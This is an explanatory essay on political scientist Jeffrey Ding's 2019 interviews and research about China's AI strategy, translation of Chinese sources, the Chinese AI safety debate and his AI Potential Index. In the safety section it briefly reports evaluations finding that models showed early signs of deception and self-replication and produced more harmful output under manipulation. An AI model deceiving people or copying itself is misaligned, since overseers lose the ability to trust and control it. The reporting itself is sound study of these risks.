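# Jeffrey Ding's interviews on studying Chinese AI from Chinese-language sources

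## The two interviews and the report behind them

Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist who studies artificial intelligence in China, largely by reading what Chinese officials, companies, scholars and journalists write about it in Chinese. In March 2018, as a graduate student at Oxford, he published *Deciphering China’s AI Dream*, a report on China's strategy for leading the world in AI and on how far the country had got. The same year he started ChinAI, a newsletter of his English translations of Chinese writing on the subject. In two long podcast interviews in 2019, he defended most of the report, withdrew some of it, and explained how other people might do the same kind of work.

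In a later interview, McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding says that Oxford's new Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) was looking for interns and preferred people who knew Chinese. He applied, and began the report on China's AI development. While researching it, he found a 500-page book on AI strategy by the technology company Tencent and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry. Few Western analysts had used it. He translated chapters and emailed them to colleagues, and the emails grew into his newsletter, ChinAI.

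By 2019 he was GovAI's lead researcher on China and a doctoral student in international relations, and had worked at the US State Department and the Hong Kong Legislative Council. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) took testimony from him that June and reported that his newsletter, ChinAI, had more than 4,000 subscribers. He later held a fellowship at Stanford. George Washington University's page *Jeffrey Ding* now lists him as an assistant professor of political science and puts ChinAI's readership at more than 12,000 subscribers. In his book, the subject of GovAI's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers with Jeffrey Ding* (2024), he argues that the rise and fall of great powers depends less on who invents a technology than on who spreads it through an economy. He had made a similar argument in both interviews.

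The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published the earlier interview, *China’s AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding* (2019), on 16 August 2019. Lucas Perry was the host. The second interview, *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), is an episode of the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. Robert Wiblin recorded the conversation in October 2019 at EA Global London, a conference of the effective altruism movement, and the episode came out on 6 February 2020. It ends with a twenty-minute extract from Ding's talk at the same conference. Listings sometimes mistakenly date the episode to 2018, the year of the report. Wiblin describes the report as last year's and about eighteen months old.

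### Why study Chinese AI

Ding told the Future of Life Institute that China matters for two reasons, which he said had an "even if" structure. The first is its capability, which he ranked second only to that of the United States based on leading firms, universities, research labs and the scale to invest. He admitted that overall national capability is abstract and hard to measure, and that he was relying partly on intuition. The second reason holds even if the press has exaggerated China's strength, because powerful people will use China as a bogeyman, or as a Sputnik-style alarm, to justify whatever they already want to do.

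Ding's example was a US National Security Council memo, leaked to the news site Axios, which proposed centralising American telecommunications to prepare for 5G. It justified this partly on the grounds that China was leading in AI. Ding acknowledged that there are links between 5G and AI, but said the memo did not make them. In the talk that Wiblin and Harris append to their episode, he also cited Mark Zuckerberg's leaked notes for testimony, which included the argument that America should not break up Facebook because it has to compete with China.

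Both examples are about American politics, but nobody can tell whether such a justification is any good without knowing what is happening in China. Ding thought careful research could make a lot of difference in a subject with a lot of misperception.

### The State Council plan

Much of the misperception he had in mind concerned a single document. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan, which has three stages. In Ding's translation the targets are these:

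| By | Standing | Core AI industry, gross output | AI-related industries, gross output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In line with the most advanced countries | RMB 150 billion (USD 22.5 billion) | RMB 1 trillion (USD 150.8 billion) |
| 2025 | World-leading in some fields | RMB 400 billion (USD 60.3 billion) | RMB 5 trillion (USD 754 billion) |
| 2030 | The world's primary centre of AI innovation | RMB 1 trillion (USD 150.8 billion) | RMB 10 trillion (USD 1.5 trillion) |

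Some English-language accounts turned these figures into "market size". Ding preferred "gross output", which means an industry's sales to final users plus its sales to other industries. To show how ambitious the targets were he set them against an estimate by the research firm iiMedia, which expected the Chinese AI industry to produce about RMB 15 billion in 2017. On that footing the 2020 target for the core industry meant tenfold growth in three years. (He assumed that the State Council was working from a similar baseline, and said so.)

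The meaning of these figures also depends heavily on what counts as "core". Ding took his definition from an earlier plan by the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central economic planning ministry. In that plan, the core covers basic research in fields such as deep learning, basic hardware and software such as chips and sensors, and applied research in areas like computer vision. It excludes smart vehicles, wearable devices and robots. This distinction is easily lost, as when the Future of Life Institute introduced its episode by describing a plan for an industry worth nearly USD 150 billion "in the next few years". In the table, a figure of about that size appears for two very different targets, one for related industries in 2020 and the other for the core industry in 2030.

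Ding built the report around this plan but did not treat it as all of China's AI strategy. The report's four parts cover the context of that strategy, its components (what the government and others do to promote chips, data, research and companies), China's capabilities, and the consequences for safety, security, the economy and social control. Ding disputes a myth in each part: that the State Council plan was the starting point of Chinese AI planning, that China's approach is top-down and monolithic, that China is winning an AI arms race, and that hardly anyone in China discusses AI ethics and safety.

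### Before July 2017

Many government plans came before the supposed starting point. Ding traces the general approach to February 2006, when the State Council issued a fifteen-year plan for science and technology with an estimated RMB 500 billion of funding, sixteen "megaprojects" and an explicit target for home-grown innovation. AI appears repeatedly in plans from 2016 onward. That year, a plan for strategic industries ranked it sixth among 69 major tasks for the central government. Also in 2016, the NDRC and three other agencies issued a three-year plan for AI, and a robotics plan set a target of 100,000 industrial robots a year by 2020. In February 2017, "Artificial Intelligence 2.0" became a separate megaproject.

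A month before the State Council plan, the city of Tianjin announced a USD 5 billion fund for the AI industry. Ding told the Future of Life Institute that Shenzhen and other cities also had their own funds and plans, and that Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba, the three big internet companies, had already made AI a core part of their business. Borrowing a phrase from Paul Triolo and other analysts at the think tank New America, he said the national government was "riding the wave".

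Chinese strategists believed China was behind in AI strategy, Ding said in the conversation that Wiblin and Harris published, because the Obama White House had put out three papers on AI beginning in 2016 and Japan already had a series of plans for robotics. Many Western observers, by contrast, took the plan as a sign that China had pulled ahead and that their own governments had to catch up. The Tencent book supports Ding's account. In the passages he translated, it calls the United States the undoubted forerunner in AI research and Japan a "robot superpower", and it describes China as having followed the United States and Canada in issuing a national strategy.

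Wiblin wondered why everybody seems to feel behind in technology. Ding thought this was partly because agencies get money by saying they are behind. He also thought people felt a vaguer anxiety about a technology so abstract that having a plan for it feels like having solved the problem.

It is less certain whether the American papers shaped the Chinese plan. Other analysts had noticed similarities between the papers and the plan, and Baidu searches for AI jumped when the first paper appeared. But the biggest jump of 2016 came after AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol that March. Two professors who advised on the State Council plan called that match a "Sputnik moment". Ding presents American influence as a reasonable hypothesis, but warns in a footnote that it may be mirror-imaging, which means assuming that other people see events the way you do.

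So Chinese AI planning clearly began before July 2017. Ding's stronger claim to Wiblin, that the central government was following the lead of companies and local governments, has less support. The table of recent AI plans in Ding's report has five entries, all from central bodies, and one of them is later than the State Council plan. These entries show that Beijing had been planning for AI for some time, but not that it was following anyone. Ding's evidence for that is the companies, Shenzhen and Tianjin. But Tianjin acted only a month before the State Council plan, when, as he notes, the national focus on AI was already widely known, so its officials may have been anticipating the plan.

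### Ministries, cities and companies

Rivalry among central government agencies is the first evidence against treating the Chinese state as monolithic. The three-year AI plan of 2016 gave the NDRC, the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the Cyberspace Administration a mandate to advance the industry. The State Council plan then called for an implementation office under the science ministry alone and did not mention the other three agencies. A researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations read this omission as the science ministry staking its claim. In December 2017 the industry ministry published its own action plan, and by the time the implementation office opened, fifteen agencies had a part in it. Ding expected the infighting to continue, citing the drafting of the 2006 plan, when scientists so resented the bureaucrats' turn towards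 megaprojects that a group of them published their criticisms in a special issue of *Nature*.

Cities compete with one another for startups. Ding told the Future of Life Institute that either Shenzhen or Guangzhou (he wasn't sure which) had drawn Jingchi, a self-driving startup with a main base in California, back to China with basically free office space. Local governments and state-owned companies also run "guidance funds", which put public money into startups alongside private capital. According to Ding's report, these funds had invested more than USD 1 billion in domestic startups, but none of the 911 funds then in existence had yet sold a stake at a profit.

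Ding saw a change in how the Chinese state works with companies. Under the older "national champion" model, he told the Future of Life Institute, the government almost builds a company from the ground up. In AI it has a "national team", for which it seeks support from firms that are already rich and international and do not need its subsidies to survive. Ding's report shows the difference in scale by comparing AI with biotechnology, where the genomics company BGI raised USD 81 million when it went public, about one three-hundredth of what Alibaba raised. In November 2017 the science ministry picked its team, with Baidu to lead on self-driving cars, Alibaba on smart cities, Tencent on medical imaging and iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, on voice. In semiconductors, where China was weak, the government was still backing national champions such as Tsinghua Unigroup.

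These companies have their own interests and sometimes push back. Ding told the Future of Life Institute that Chinese multinationals, as well as American ones, objected to a draft cybersecurity law that threatened to stop firms from taking data out of China. But the companies may still have little independence. By the time of the report, more than 35 technology companies had set up internal Communist Party committees, and regulators were discussing stakes of about one per cent that would give officials a seat on company boards. The government had also banned some video games as addictive, at great cost to Tencent. Ding judged that managers still made most daily and long-term decisions, because such huge firms are very hard to micromanage. That sounds right, but it doesn't settle what happens when the party cares about a particular decision, and the games ban suggests that the party then wins.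 Ding's 2018 account allows for this, since it gives the central government "an important guiding role" and denies only that it is the sole actor.

### What Ding would change

Near the end of the August interview with the Future of Life Institute, Perry asked Ding what he would now do differently. Ding said the biggest change would be to the part of the report on components. He had been new to the field, had read mostly work by China-watchers, and had "probably overemphasized" government policy at the expense of what was happening locally. He would have spent more time on neglected places and firms. His example was iFlytek, which has close ties to the state. State-owned bodies hold a large share of the company, and it was setting up research institutes with a university to train its next generation of staff.

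The concession is awkward because his report argued against the idea of a monolithic state but drew much of its evidence from documents issued at the top of that state. If anything, the concession strengthens his argument about localities, but it also means the report is a poor source of evidence for that argument.

Ding supplies some of what was missing in the later interview with the McKinsey Global Institute. He cites research finding that local and provincial governments account for more than half of China's public spending on science and technology, and he describes two cities. Hefei, which is inland and less attractive to newcomers, specialised in speech recognition around iFlytek and the University of Science and Technology of China. Hangzhou, which already had Alibaba and Zhejiang University, sought a broader mix of AI companies and attracted them with cloud subsidies and tax credits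 for offices. The spending figure suggests that local policy was important, though two selected cities can't show what the typical city does.

Chinese policy since then partly supports Ding's account. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, quotes an official slogan that sums up the current approach: the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. Provinces and cities compete for talent and invest in sectors prioritised by the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan (2026–30), including AI. This is close to the arrangement Ding described, in which the central government names the priorities and everyone else scrambles to profit from them. Computing infrastructure fits his account less well because the state has directed its development more closely. Under a national strategy launched in 2022, data-centre clusters have been built in western provinces such as Guizhou and Gansu, where land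 and power are cheap. Yu also describes procurement mandates and informal guidance that steer state-linked data centres away from the American chipmaker Nvidia and towards domestic chips.

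## Finding, translating and interpreting Chinese sources

Many of the documents behind Ding's account of Chinese planning were public, but few people outside China had read them. Chinese AI specialists commonly read English, but few English-speaking ones read Chinese, so information flows mostly into China. Ding calls this a language asymmetry. Andrew Ng, a former chief scientist at Baidu, had made the same point years earlier, according to TechNode's *China Tech Talk 76* (2019).

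In an article on what he had learned from a year of translating, Ding writes that when DeepMind or OpenAI announces a breakthrough, Chinese outlets translate and analyse the news within a day or two. Little had changed by April 2025, when he said in the Future of Life Institute interview *Inside China's AI Strategy* that news from DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI led the Chinese technology accounts he followed every day.

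Ding argued for using Chinese sources by asking Wiblin to imagine a German who wants to know about Silicon Valley. The German would read the American press rather than rely on *Der Spiegel*, which might have three people covering the place. By the same reasoning, someone who wants to know about Chinese AI should read Chinese news, or translations of it. Ding estimated that his own reading on the subject was about 60 per cent in Mandarin and 40 per cent in English. He added that some of the best work was still in English, and that foreign correspondents get stories that China's censored media can't carry.

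That last concession weakens the analogy. The German loses little by reading only American newspapers, because they are free to embarrass American companies and officials, but someone who read only the Chinese press would miss whatever the censors had kept out. The analogy works much better for technical and commercial matters, where Chinese writers can be blunt. In 2018, when English-language outlets ran headlines saying that China's technology giants were outspending Silicon Valley on AI, the investment writer Li Guofei interviewed Tencent insiders and described a company whose departments hoarded customer data as private property. Li wrote that "pitifully few" engineers worked solely on algorithms.

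### Finding texts

Ding told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that finding something worth translating is about half the work on an issue of ChinAI, and translation and analysis are the other half. He reads government plans, think-tank white papers, company books, professional journals and technology media such as Leiphone and Jiqizhixin. He also follows public accounts on the messaging app WeChat, which are much like blogs. He likes technical white papers, reports by Chinese consulting firms and human-interest journalism. He mentions the magazine *Renwu*, which has reported on delivery drivers who ride against the traffic to meet an algorithm's deadlines. He gets more leads from friends' posts and colleagues' arguments in group chats. A newcomer doesn't have these contacts, which may be why ChinAI's outside contributors tend to struggle to find the right article, even though they can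 translate one.

The newsletter's "Around the Horn" issues show part of this search. Ding scans his usual sources, picks ten articles from the past week or so, and gives each a short summary, a note on the source and a link to the Chinese original. Readers then vote on which he should translate in full, and paying subscribers' votes count for more. ChinAI's *Around the Horn (21st episode)*, from late summer 2025, included two reports on data by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank. It also included an analysis of the State Council's new "AI+" plan, a field test of face recognition at tourist sites, and a long piece about an ice factory in a heatwave. Ding is candid in his notes on sources. In ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, from mid-2026, he says he has followed one account since 2021 but hasn't browsed it closely.

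Selecting articles this way can mislead readers even when the translations are accurate. Ding chooses the ten articles, and English-speaking readers then choose among them according to their own preoccupations. Headlines can mislead too. Ding once introduced the philosopher Zhao Tingyang as the "Nick Bostrom of China", after the Oxford philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, and later admitted to the Future of Life Institute that he used the label mainly to get people to read.

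Readers can check some of Ding's work. The nine losing articles stay on the page with their links, and his full translations are public and name the original's author, outlet and date. This helps readers catch a bad translation, but not judge whether the article is typical. Comparing his choices with someone else's helps with that. The research group ETO runs Scout, a search tool for Chinese-language news and commentary on technology, which Ding describes as an early prototype of automated scanning. The selections in ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) lean towards government policy and semiconductors, so their gaps differ from Ding's. *AI Under Heaven—01*, from the Australian think tank ASPI, is the first issue of another newsletter based on Chinese primary sources.

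Some Chinese material has become harder to get. In April 2023 CNKI, the main Chinese academic database, suspended many foreign universities' access to dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. This affects work like Ding's less than it affects historians or economists, because technology media and think-tank reports are mostly on the open web. But web pages also disappear, and Ding says that every week he uses the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of them.

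### Translating them

Ding starts every translation by putting the text into Google Translate, then corrects it line by line. He looks up idioms in Pleco, a Chinese dictionary app. He told Wiblin and Harris that he noticed Google Translate's French and Chinese suddenly get much better in the summer of 2016, while he was working at the American embassy in Senegal. Google switched to neural networks that year. According to *AI’s Talent for Translation Lowers Language Barriers*, a second jump began in 2017 with transformers, networks that take in a whole passage at once rather than going word by word. Today's language models are transformers, but Ding was still starting with Google Translate in 2025.

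Some translators have found language models more useful for conversation than for drafts. Ding translated Anne's *In the AI era, is translation already dead?* (2024), an op-ed from the *Financial Times*'s Chinese site. Anne rated ChatGPT's drafts no better than Google's. But when she couldn't think of a natural Chinese phrase, she could now ask ChatGPT at any hour instead of calling her sister, a student of Chinese linguistics.

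She also describes an error that both Google Translate and ChatGPT made when translating an English abstract into Chinese. The abstract reported "limited evidence" that bilingual children learn to speak later than others, which in an academic paper means that the evidence is too weak to support the conclusion. Both systems wrote that there was some evidence for it, which is nearly the opposite. Their translations read smoothly, without the clumsy phrasing that would have made a reader suspicious.

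It is hard to say how often this happens now. A Tencent researcher reports that GPT-4 beat older translation engines on literary texts such as web novels, in an interview with the trade publication Slator, *Inside Tencent’s Research on GPT-4 Machine Translation with Longyue Wang*. In *GenAIese*, Zou, Li and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 on 11 academic texts totaling 3,498 sentences. DeepSeek-V3 got higher quality scores, and GPT-4o used a richer vocabulary. But the models translated from English into Chinese, the reverse of what a reader of Chinese sources needs, and the quality scores came from automatic measures. The results show that language models could translate capably by 2025, but they probably understate what is possible at the end of 2026, since current models are well ahead of all those tested.

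Some Chinese terms are hard for even the best translators. *Anquan* means both safety and security, which English-speaking AI researchers try to keep separate, using "safety" for preventing accidents and "security" for preventing misuse or unauthorised access. Ding usually writes "safety/security" and lets the reader work out which is meant. The Chinese term for "value alignment" is easier to misread, because the literal translation looks right. Sometimes it has its usual English meaning of getting powerful AI systems to do what people intend. At other times, Ding told the Future of Life Institute, it means making sure that a language model doesn't produce politically sensitive content. Readers can only tell which meaning applies by knowing who wrote the text and why.

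### Naming the actor

For this reason Ding tries to name the specific actor, such as the Communist Party leadership, a local government, a company or a think tank, rather than write "China", so that one person's words don't stand for a country of more than a billion people. He calls the habit of writing "China" in such cases the China abstraction problem. He makes an exception for headlines, which have to be short, and admitted in his London talk that *Deciphering China's AI Dream* breaks the rule to get a better title. The *China x AI Reference List* (2025), a reading list he commented on, similarly advises caution about any source that claims "China does X".

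Ding's example in the talk was a vote on the 5G mobile network standard, in which the Chinese company Lenovo voted for a proposal from the American firm Qualcomm over one from Huawei. He said the vote leaked and caused an uproar in China, and Lenovo had to apologise publicly and say that it hadn't really voted against Huawei. The example is good, but he got several details wrong.

The 2016 votes at 3GPP, the industry body that sets mobile standards, were on methods of correcting errors in radio transmission. Qualcomm backed a method called LDPC and Huawei one called polar code. TechNode (2018) describes the votes. In the vote on the data channel, which carries users' traffic, Lenovo chose pure LDPC, which won. Most Chinese manufacturers preferred a combination of LDPC and polar code, and only Huawei voted for polar code alone. Another vote followed that November on the control channel, which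 carries the network's own signals. Lenovo chose polar code, which won.

The records had apparently been public all along, so nobody seems to have leaked them, but they spread online in China only in May 2018. According to Sixth Tone's *China’s Tech Luminaries Back Lenovo Amid Public Backlash*, Lenovo's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, explained both votes in a letter to employees and called for unity in a "war" over the company's honour, which was not exactly an apology. A Lenovo vice president, Huang Ying, said that many other Chinese firms had also supported LDPC, according to China Policy's *global 5G standards*. She had an obvious interest in saying so, and her claim fits TechNode's account only if votes for the combination count as support.

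The corrected story supports Ding's view better than his own version does. If no other Chinese company would vote for Huawei's method on its own, there was no single Chinese position for Lenovo to betray. But the aftermath shows how others can impose one later. Caixin Global's *Lenovo Spotlights China’s Worrisome Mixing of Technology and Nationalism* (2018) reports that nearly a hundred technology leaders, including the founders of Alibaba and Baidu, signed an open letter calling the politicisation "a sad thing for society". Liu wrote that Chinese companies should be united. After such an experience, a company may well vote differently next time, whatever its engineers think.

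### Proclamation and practice

Chinese analysts make the same mistake about the United States. In 2025, Ding told the Future of Life Institute about two CAICT researchers who believed that Washington had a "whole of government" approach to emerging technologies. They cited the Biden administration's list of about twenty critical technologies and similar lists from various offices. Ding knew that the lists were haphazard, that the Departments of Energy and Defense had quite different ones, and that no process coordinated them. The researchers understood the language and had read the right documents, but they mistook a set of lists for a strategy.

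Ding thought Western accounts of China's social credit system made a similar leap. Many people abroad imagined that it used AI to score citizens. Official documents contained vague promises to add AI and big data, but researchers who had looked at the system in operation, including Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School, found blacklists and credit scoring with no machine learning. Daum thought Westerners were projecting their worst fears about technology onto China. Ding was relying on these specialists, not his own research, and was describing the system as it was in 2019. He agreed with Wiblin that people should worry about what it might become.

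Ding also warned against concluding that fears of high-tech surveillance were imaginary. He cited a *New York Times* report by Paul Mozur about neighbourhoods in Xinjiang and other provinces where face-recognition systems counted the people they identified as Uyghurs or other ethnic minorities. An alarm went off if the count passed a threshold within a certain time. Ding had earlier named two companies involved in Xinjiang, SenseTime and Megvii. At a security trade fair in 2017, Megvii became an official technical support unit for a police video laboratory in Xinjiang. He still thought it important to describe such systems' abilities accurately, because camera costs, computing power and the limits of face recognition made continuous tracking difficult.

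The social credit and Uyghur alarm cases show that reading Chinese sources is not enough. Reading official plans literally would have exaggerated social credit, and Ding's source for the Uyghur alarms was an American newspaper. Chinese publications can discuss face recognition. The Nandu Personal Information Protection Research Center tested it at tourist sites, and by early 2019 had assessed the privacy policies of 1,550 websites and apps. But the center mostly examines businesses. Ding told Wiblin that nobody could publicly discuss the ethics of using face recognition against minorities. In his judgement, the Chinese government hadn't acknowledged the re-education camps in Xinjiang until foreign governments, activists and journalists spoke out. On subjects like these, readers can infer very little about what is happening from a lack of Chinese sources.

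### The debate on AI safety

The fourth myth in Ding's 2018 report was that hardly anyone in China discusses AI ethics or safety. He thought people believed it partly because they hadn't read what Chinese authors wrote about it. The book by Tencent and CAICT discussed the Asilomar Principles, guidelines that researchers drew up at a 2017 conference in California, and called for strong regulation. Zhao Tingyang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote a long essay on AI's near-term and long-term dangers, including superintelligence. Zhou Zhihua, who runs a leading AI laboratory at Nanjing University, argued in a China Computer Federation publication that even if "strong AI" (roughly, a machine with human-level intelligence) is possible, researchers should stay away from it.

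Zhou's essay made the biggest impression on Ding. It had appeared in an outlet that prominent Chinese computer scientists read, and as far as he knew, no one in his field had looked at it before his group went searching. He told the Future of Life Institute that he had "updated significantly" as he read more. Official texts also discussed the subject. The State Council plan raises concerns about human-robot alienation, and a 2018 white paper on AI standards, which Ding translated, says an AI system's design goals should agree with the interests and ethics of most people.

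A few good documents are enough to refute the claim that there is no discussion, but they can't show how many researchers share Zhou's view or whether anyone acts on it. In 2019, Ding told the Future of Life Institute that statements of principle "don't have teeth" unless somebody enforces them and pays for research. He expected Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba to put profit first, much as Google and Microsoft do. He told Wiblin that China had no safety community as mature as those in Britain and the United States.

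By 2025, the evidence on Chinese AI safety work included more than essays. Chinese universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks had founded an association called CnAISDA, and the newsletter AI Safety in China quotes the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao on the growing number of technical safety teams in the country. That July, Shanghai AI Laboratory published a roughly 100-page assessment of about twenty Chinese and Western models. According to Import AI's *LLM bias; China cares about the same safety risks as us* (2025), the models posed some real risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and showed early signs of deception and self-replication. Reasoning models were more capable in general but less safe. Western laboratories had reported similar results. Staff of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety, contributed to the assessment,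 so it isn't evidence of how a typical Chinese developer behaves.

CAICT's tests come closer to ordinary industry practice. It launched a safety benchmark in April 2024, and in July 2025 it released assessments of how safely 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu write code. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* gives the results:

| CAICT's rating | Number of models |
|---|---|
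| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

CAICT also found that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200 per cent when testers tried to manipulate it. ChinAI reports that the AI agents CAICT tested in the second quarter of 2026 mostly followed the rules on content but often behaved harmfully in other ways.

These tests are much better evidence than a principle in a white paper, because someone ran them and published bad results. But CAICT left most of its results anonymous, so an outsider often can't tell which company has the problem. Some of the work also concerns the other meaning of *anquan*. For example, CAICT and Ant Group found that 6 per cent of the reasoning processes they examined in DeepSeek's R1 model touched on sensitive categories, and labelled this a content security risk. So not every such test addresses the dangers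 that worried Zhou.

Ding himself had trouble keeping up with this material. He concluded in one issue of ChinAI that CAICT's benchmark had narrowed over time, with much of it devoted to hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). He later found CAICT's coding assessments and corrected himself in an issue on a 40-page CAICT report, of which he said he had read only half. Since Ding missed a major set of tests by an organisation he follows closely, another researcher's failure to find something is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

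AI Safety in China reports that Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, spoke at an event in Paris and linked CnAISDA's mission to Chinese concerns about safety in AI's applications and about "future AI risks" at a time of "technological explosion". Her speech is evidence of what a former senior diplomat is willing to say abroad, but poor evidence of what China's leaders privately intend, or of what they would give up for safety if it slowed Chinese companies down.

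The rules are a better guide to that, and they were still fairly loose when ChinAI covered them in March 2026. The same issue links to an interview with Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing who runs a university institute on AI governance. She explained that Chinese regulation of frontier AI doesn't require developers to red-team their models regularly, which means having testers try to make a model misbehave. It relies mainly on researchers to act ethically and report problems to the government in time.

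## Testing claims about Chinese AI capability

Chinese documents are a good source on what people in China plan and worry about, but a poor one on how Chinese AI compares with other countries' AI. In 2018 many people outside China believed that China was winning an AI arms race, which Ding's report listed as the third of four myths. He answered it with his AI Potential Index (AIPI), which scored a country from 0 to 100 by its share of the world's AI capability. China scored 17 and the United States 33, so he concluded that China had about half of America's capability.

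By October 2019, Ding no longer believed in the index. Working through its simple arithmetic shows that only part of his conclusion holds.

### The AI Potential Index

Ding divided AI development into four "drivers": hardware, data, research and the commercial sector. For each driver, he looked for figures he could express as shares of a world total, and averaged them if he had more than one. He then averaged the four results, weighting each driver equally.

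| Driver | Measures, as shares of the world total (China / US) | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production, 2015 (4% / 50%); financing for makers of FPGAs, a reprogrammable type of chip, 2017 (7.6% / 42.4%) | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users, 2016 (20% / 5.5%) | 20 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts (13.1% / 26.2%); presentations at AAAI, a leading AI conference, 2015 (20.5% / 48.4%) | 16.8 | 37.3 |
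| Commercial sector | AI companies, 2017 (23% / 42%); investment in AI companies, 2012–16 (6.6% / 43.4%); equity funding for AI startups, 2017 (48% / 38%) | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Average | | 17 | 33 |

In the index, China led only on data, by 14.5 points, and trailed by 76.1 points on the other three drivers combined. Qi Lu, then Baidu's chief operating officer, argued that the lead in data would outweigh everything else. Ding used the index to test this claim. For the two countries to tie, data would have to count about 5.2 times as much as each of the other drivers (76.1 divided by 14.5), but Ding's answer was "over four". He had multiplied the data scores by a factor, divided the other scores by the same factor, and found that the countries tied at 2.29. The relative weight of data is the square of that factor, but he rounded 2.29 down to two before squaring it, which understated his case against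 Lu.

The choice of figures matters more than the weights. Chinese companies received 48 per cent of the world's funding for AI startups in 2017 but 11.3 per cent in 2016. With the 2016 figure, China's score falls from 17 to 14, so the jump in funding in 2017 accounts for nearly a fifth of the total. Other figures in the same report would have raised China's score. One Chinese study put China's share of AI investment at 33 per cent rather than 6.6, and using that study for both countries lifts China from 53 to 58 per cent of the American score. Using supercomputers as the measure of hardware instead raises China to 61 per cent, because in June 2017 it had 159 of the world's 500 fastest machines and the United States had 168. Dropping the data driver cuts China to 39 per cent.

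Ding compared Chinese and American data by counting mobile phone users, because he had found forecasts of China's share of the world's data but none of America's. There is a good case for dropping this measure. Ding later told Wiblin and Harris that the number of phone users makes no meaningful difference to which country will lead in self-driving cars. Wiblin recalled joking with another guest, Helen Toner, that the Chinese army could use data on shoppers to recommend products to Americans, the point being that such data has little military use.

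The hardware driver is also flawed because the index has no separate measure of graphics processors (GPUs), which Ding's report describes as the best chips for training AI. Four of the ten leading American chipmakers specialised in GPUs, while none of the ten leading Chinese ones did. Averaging the drivers also lets strength in one make up for weakness in another. A country with every phone in the world but no chips, researchers or companies would score 25, well above China's score.

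The United States leads in all these versions. The index is therefore reasonable evidence that China wasn't ahead in 2018, but not that it was half as capable as the United States.

### The technology abstraction problem

Ding told Wiblin that people at GovAI had argued over whether to release the index. In his London talk he said it was not a good approximation and blamed what he calls the technology abstraction problem, the error of treating "AI" as one thing that a country can lead in. He gave the Future of Life Institute an example from the news site Defense One, which had called China the world leader in GANs (generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images and other data). Ding thought the claim wasn't coherent because it could mean that China had the best GAN researchers, published the most papers or had put GANs to military use, and each of these needs different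 evidence.

Ding had already made a second attempt in his June 2019 testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. According to the summary in *China's Current Capabilities, Policies, and Industrial Ecosystem in AI*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, he broke down the "fuzzy concept" of national capability in three ways.

One way Ding assessed AI capability was by scientific inputs and outputs, such as research spending and publications. The 2018 report shows why he wanted to separate quality from quantity. China had passed the United States in the volume of AI research in 2014, but American and British work was more influential, judging by citations. China had about 39,200 AI experts to America's 78,700, and only a quarter of the Chinese experts had more than ten years' experience, compared with nearly half of the Americans.

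Ding also divided the AI industry into layers. The bottom layer consists of open-source frameworks, such as Google's TensorFlow, that programmers use to build AI systems. American companies had developed 66 per cent of these, according to a white paper that Ding cited. He considered this a strategic advantage because programmers who learn on a company's framework also help to improve it and are easier for that company to recruit. The next layer consists of algorithms that companies license to one another, and the one above that consists of finished products like smart speakers.

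Ding also compared subfields. China published 900 patents on face recognition in 2017, while American applicants filed fewer than 150. He expected Chinese companies to be better at processing Chinese. But he told the Future of Life Institute that Google's Waymo and General Motors' Cruise were "lapping the field" in self-driving cars. He also said that from 2003 to 2015 the United States had more than seven times as many military patents with "autonomous" or "unmanned" in the abstract. He concluded that China was not poised to overtake the United States, which had structural advantages in research quality, the bottom layer and key subfields.

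All this is much easier to check than a single score. But patents are a weak measure of ability, and Ding acknowledged that the face-recognition figures might partly reflect China's enthusiasm for surveillance. He also still had to judge that America's software frameworks counted for more than China's face recognition to conclude that China wasn't about to overtake America.

### Arms races and relative gains

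Ding also objected to the phrase "arms race", telling the Future of Life Institute that military AI has no unit rivals can count. In the Cold War, Americans could count Soviet missiles and worry about a gap, and in the nineteenth century Britain and France could count each other's ironclads (armoured steamships). AI may improve an army's logistics and communications as much as its weapons, and nobody can measure most of that without a war. He accepted that countries would compete over particular military uses of AI.

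This argument looks weaker in 2026 than it did in 2019. Chips can be counted, and Ding himself told Wiblin that people could track how much computing power others have. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports that the American AI company Anthropic, in a policy paper of May 2026, treated access to advanced chips as the critical bottleneck and urged democracies to defend their lead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* attributes the Biden administration's chip restrictions partly to a belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) would gain irreversible dominance. A government that believes this will race even if it can't count what its rival has. Ding still has a point about what the count means, because counting chips doesn't measure military strength as directly as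 counting missiles does. A chip's military value depends on what an army manages to do with it.

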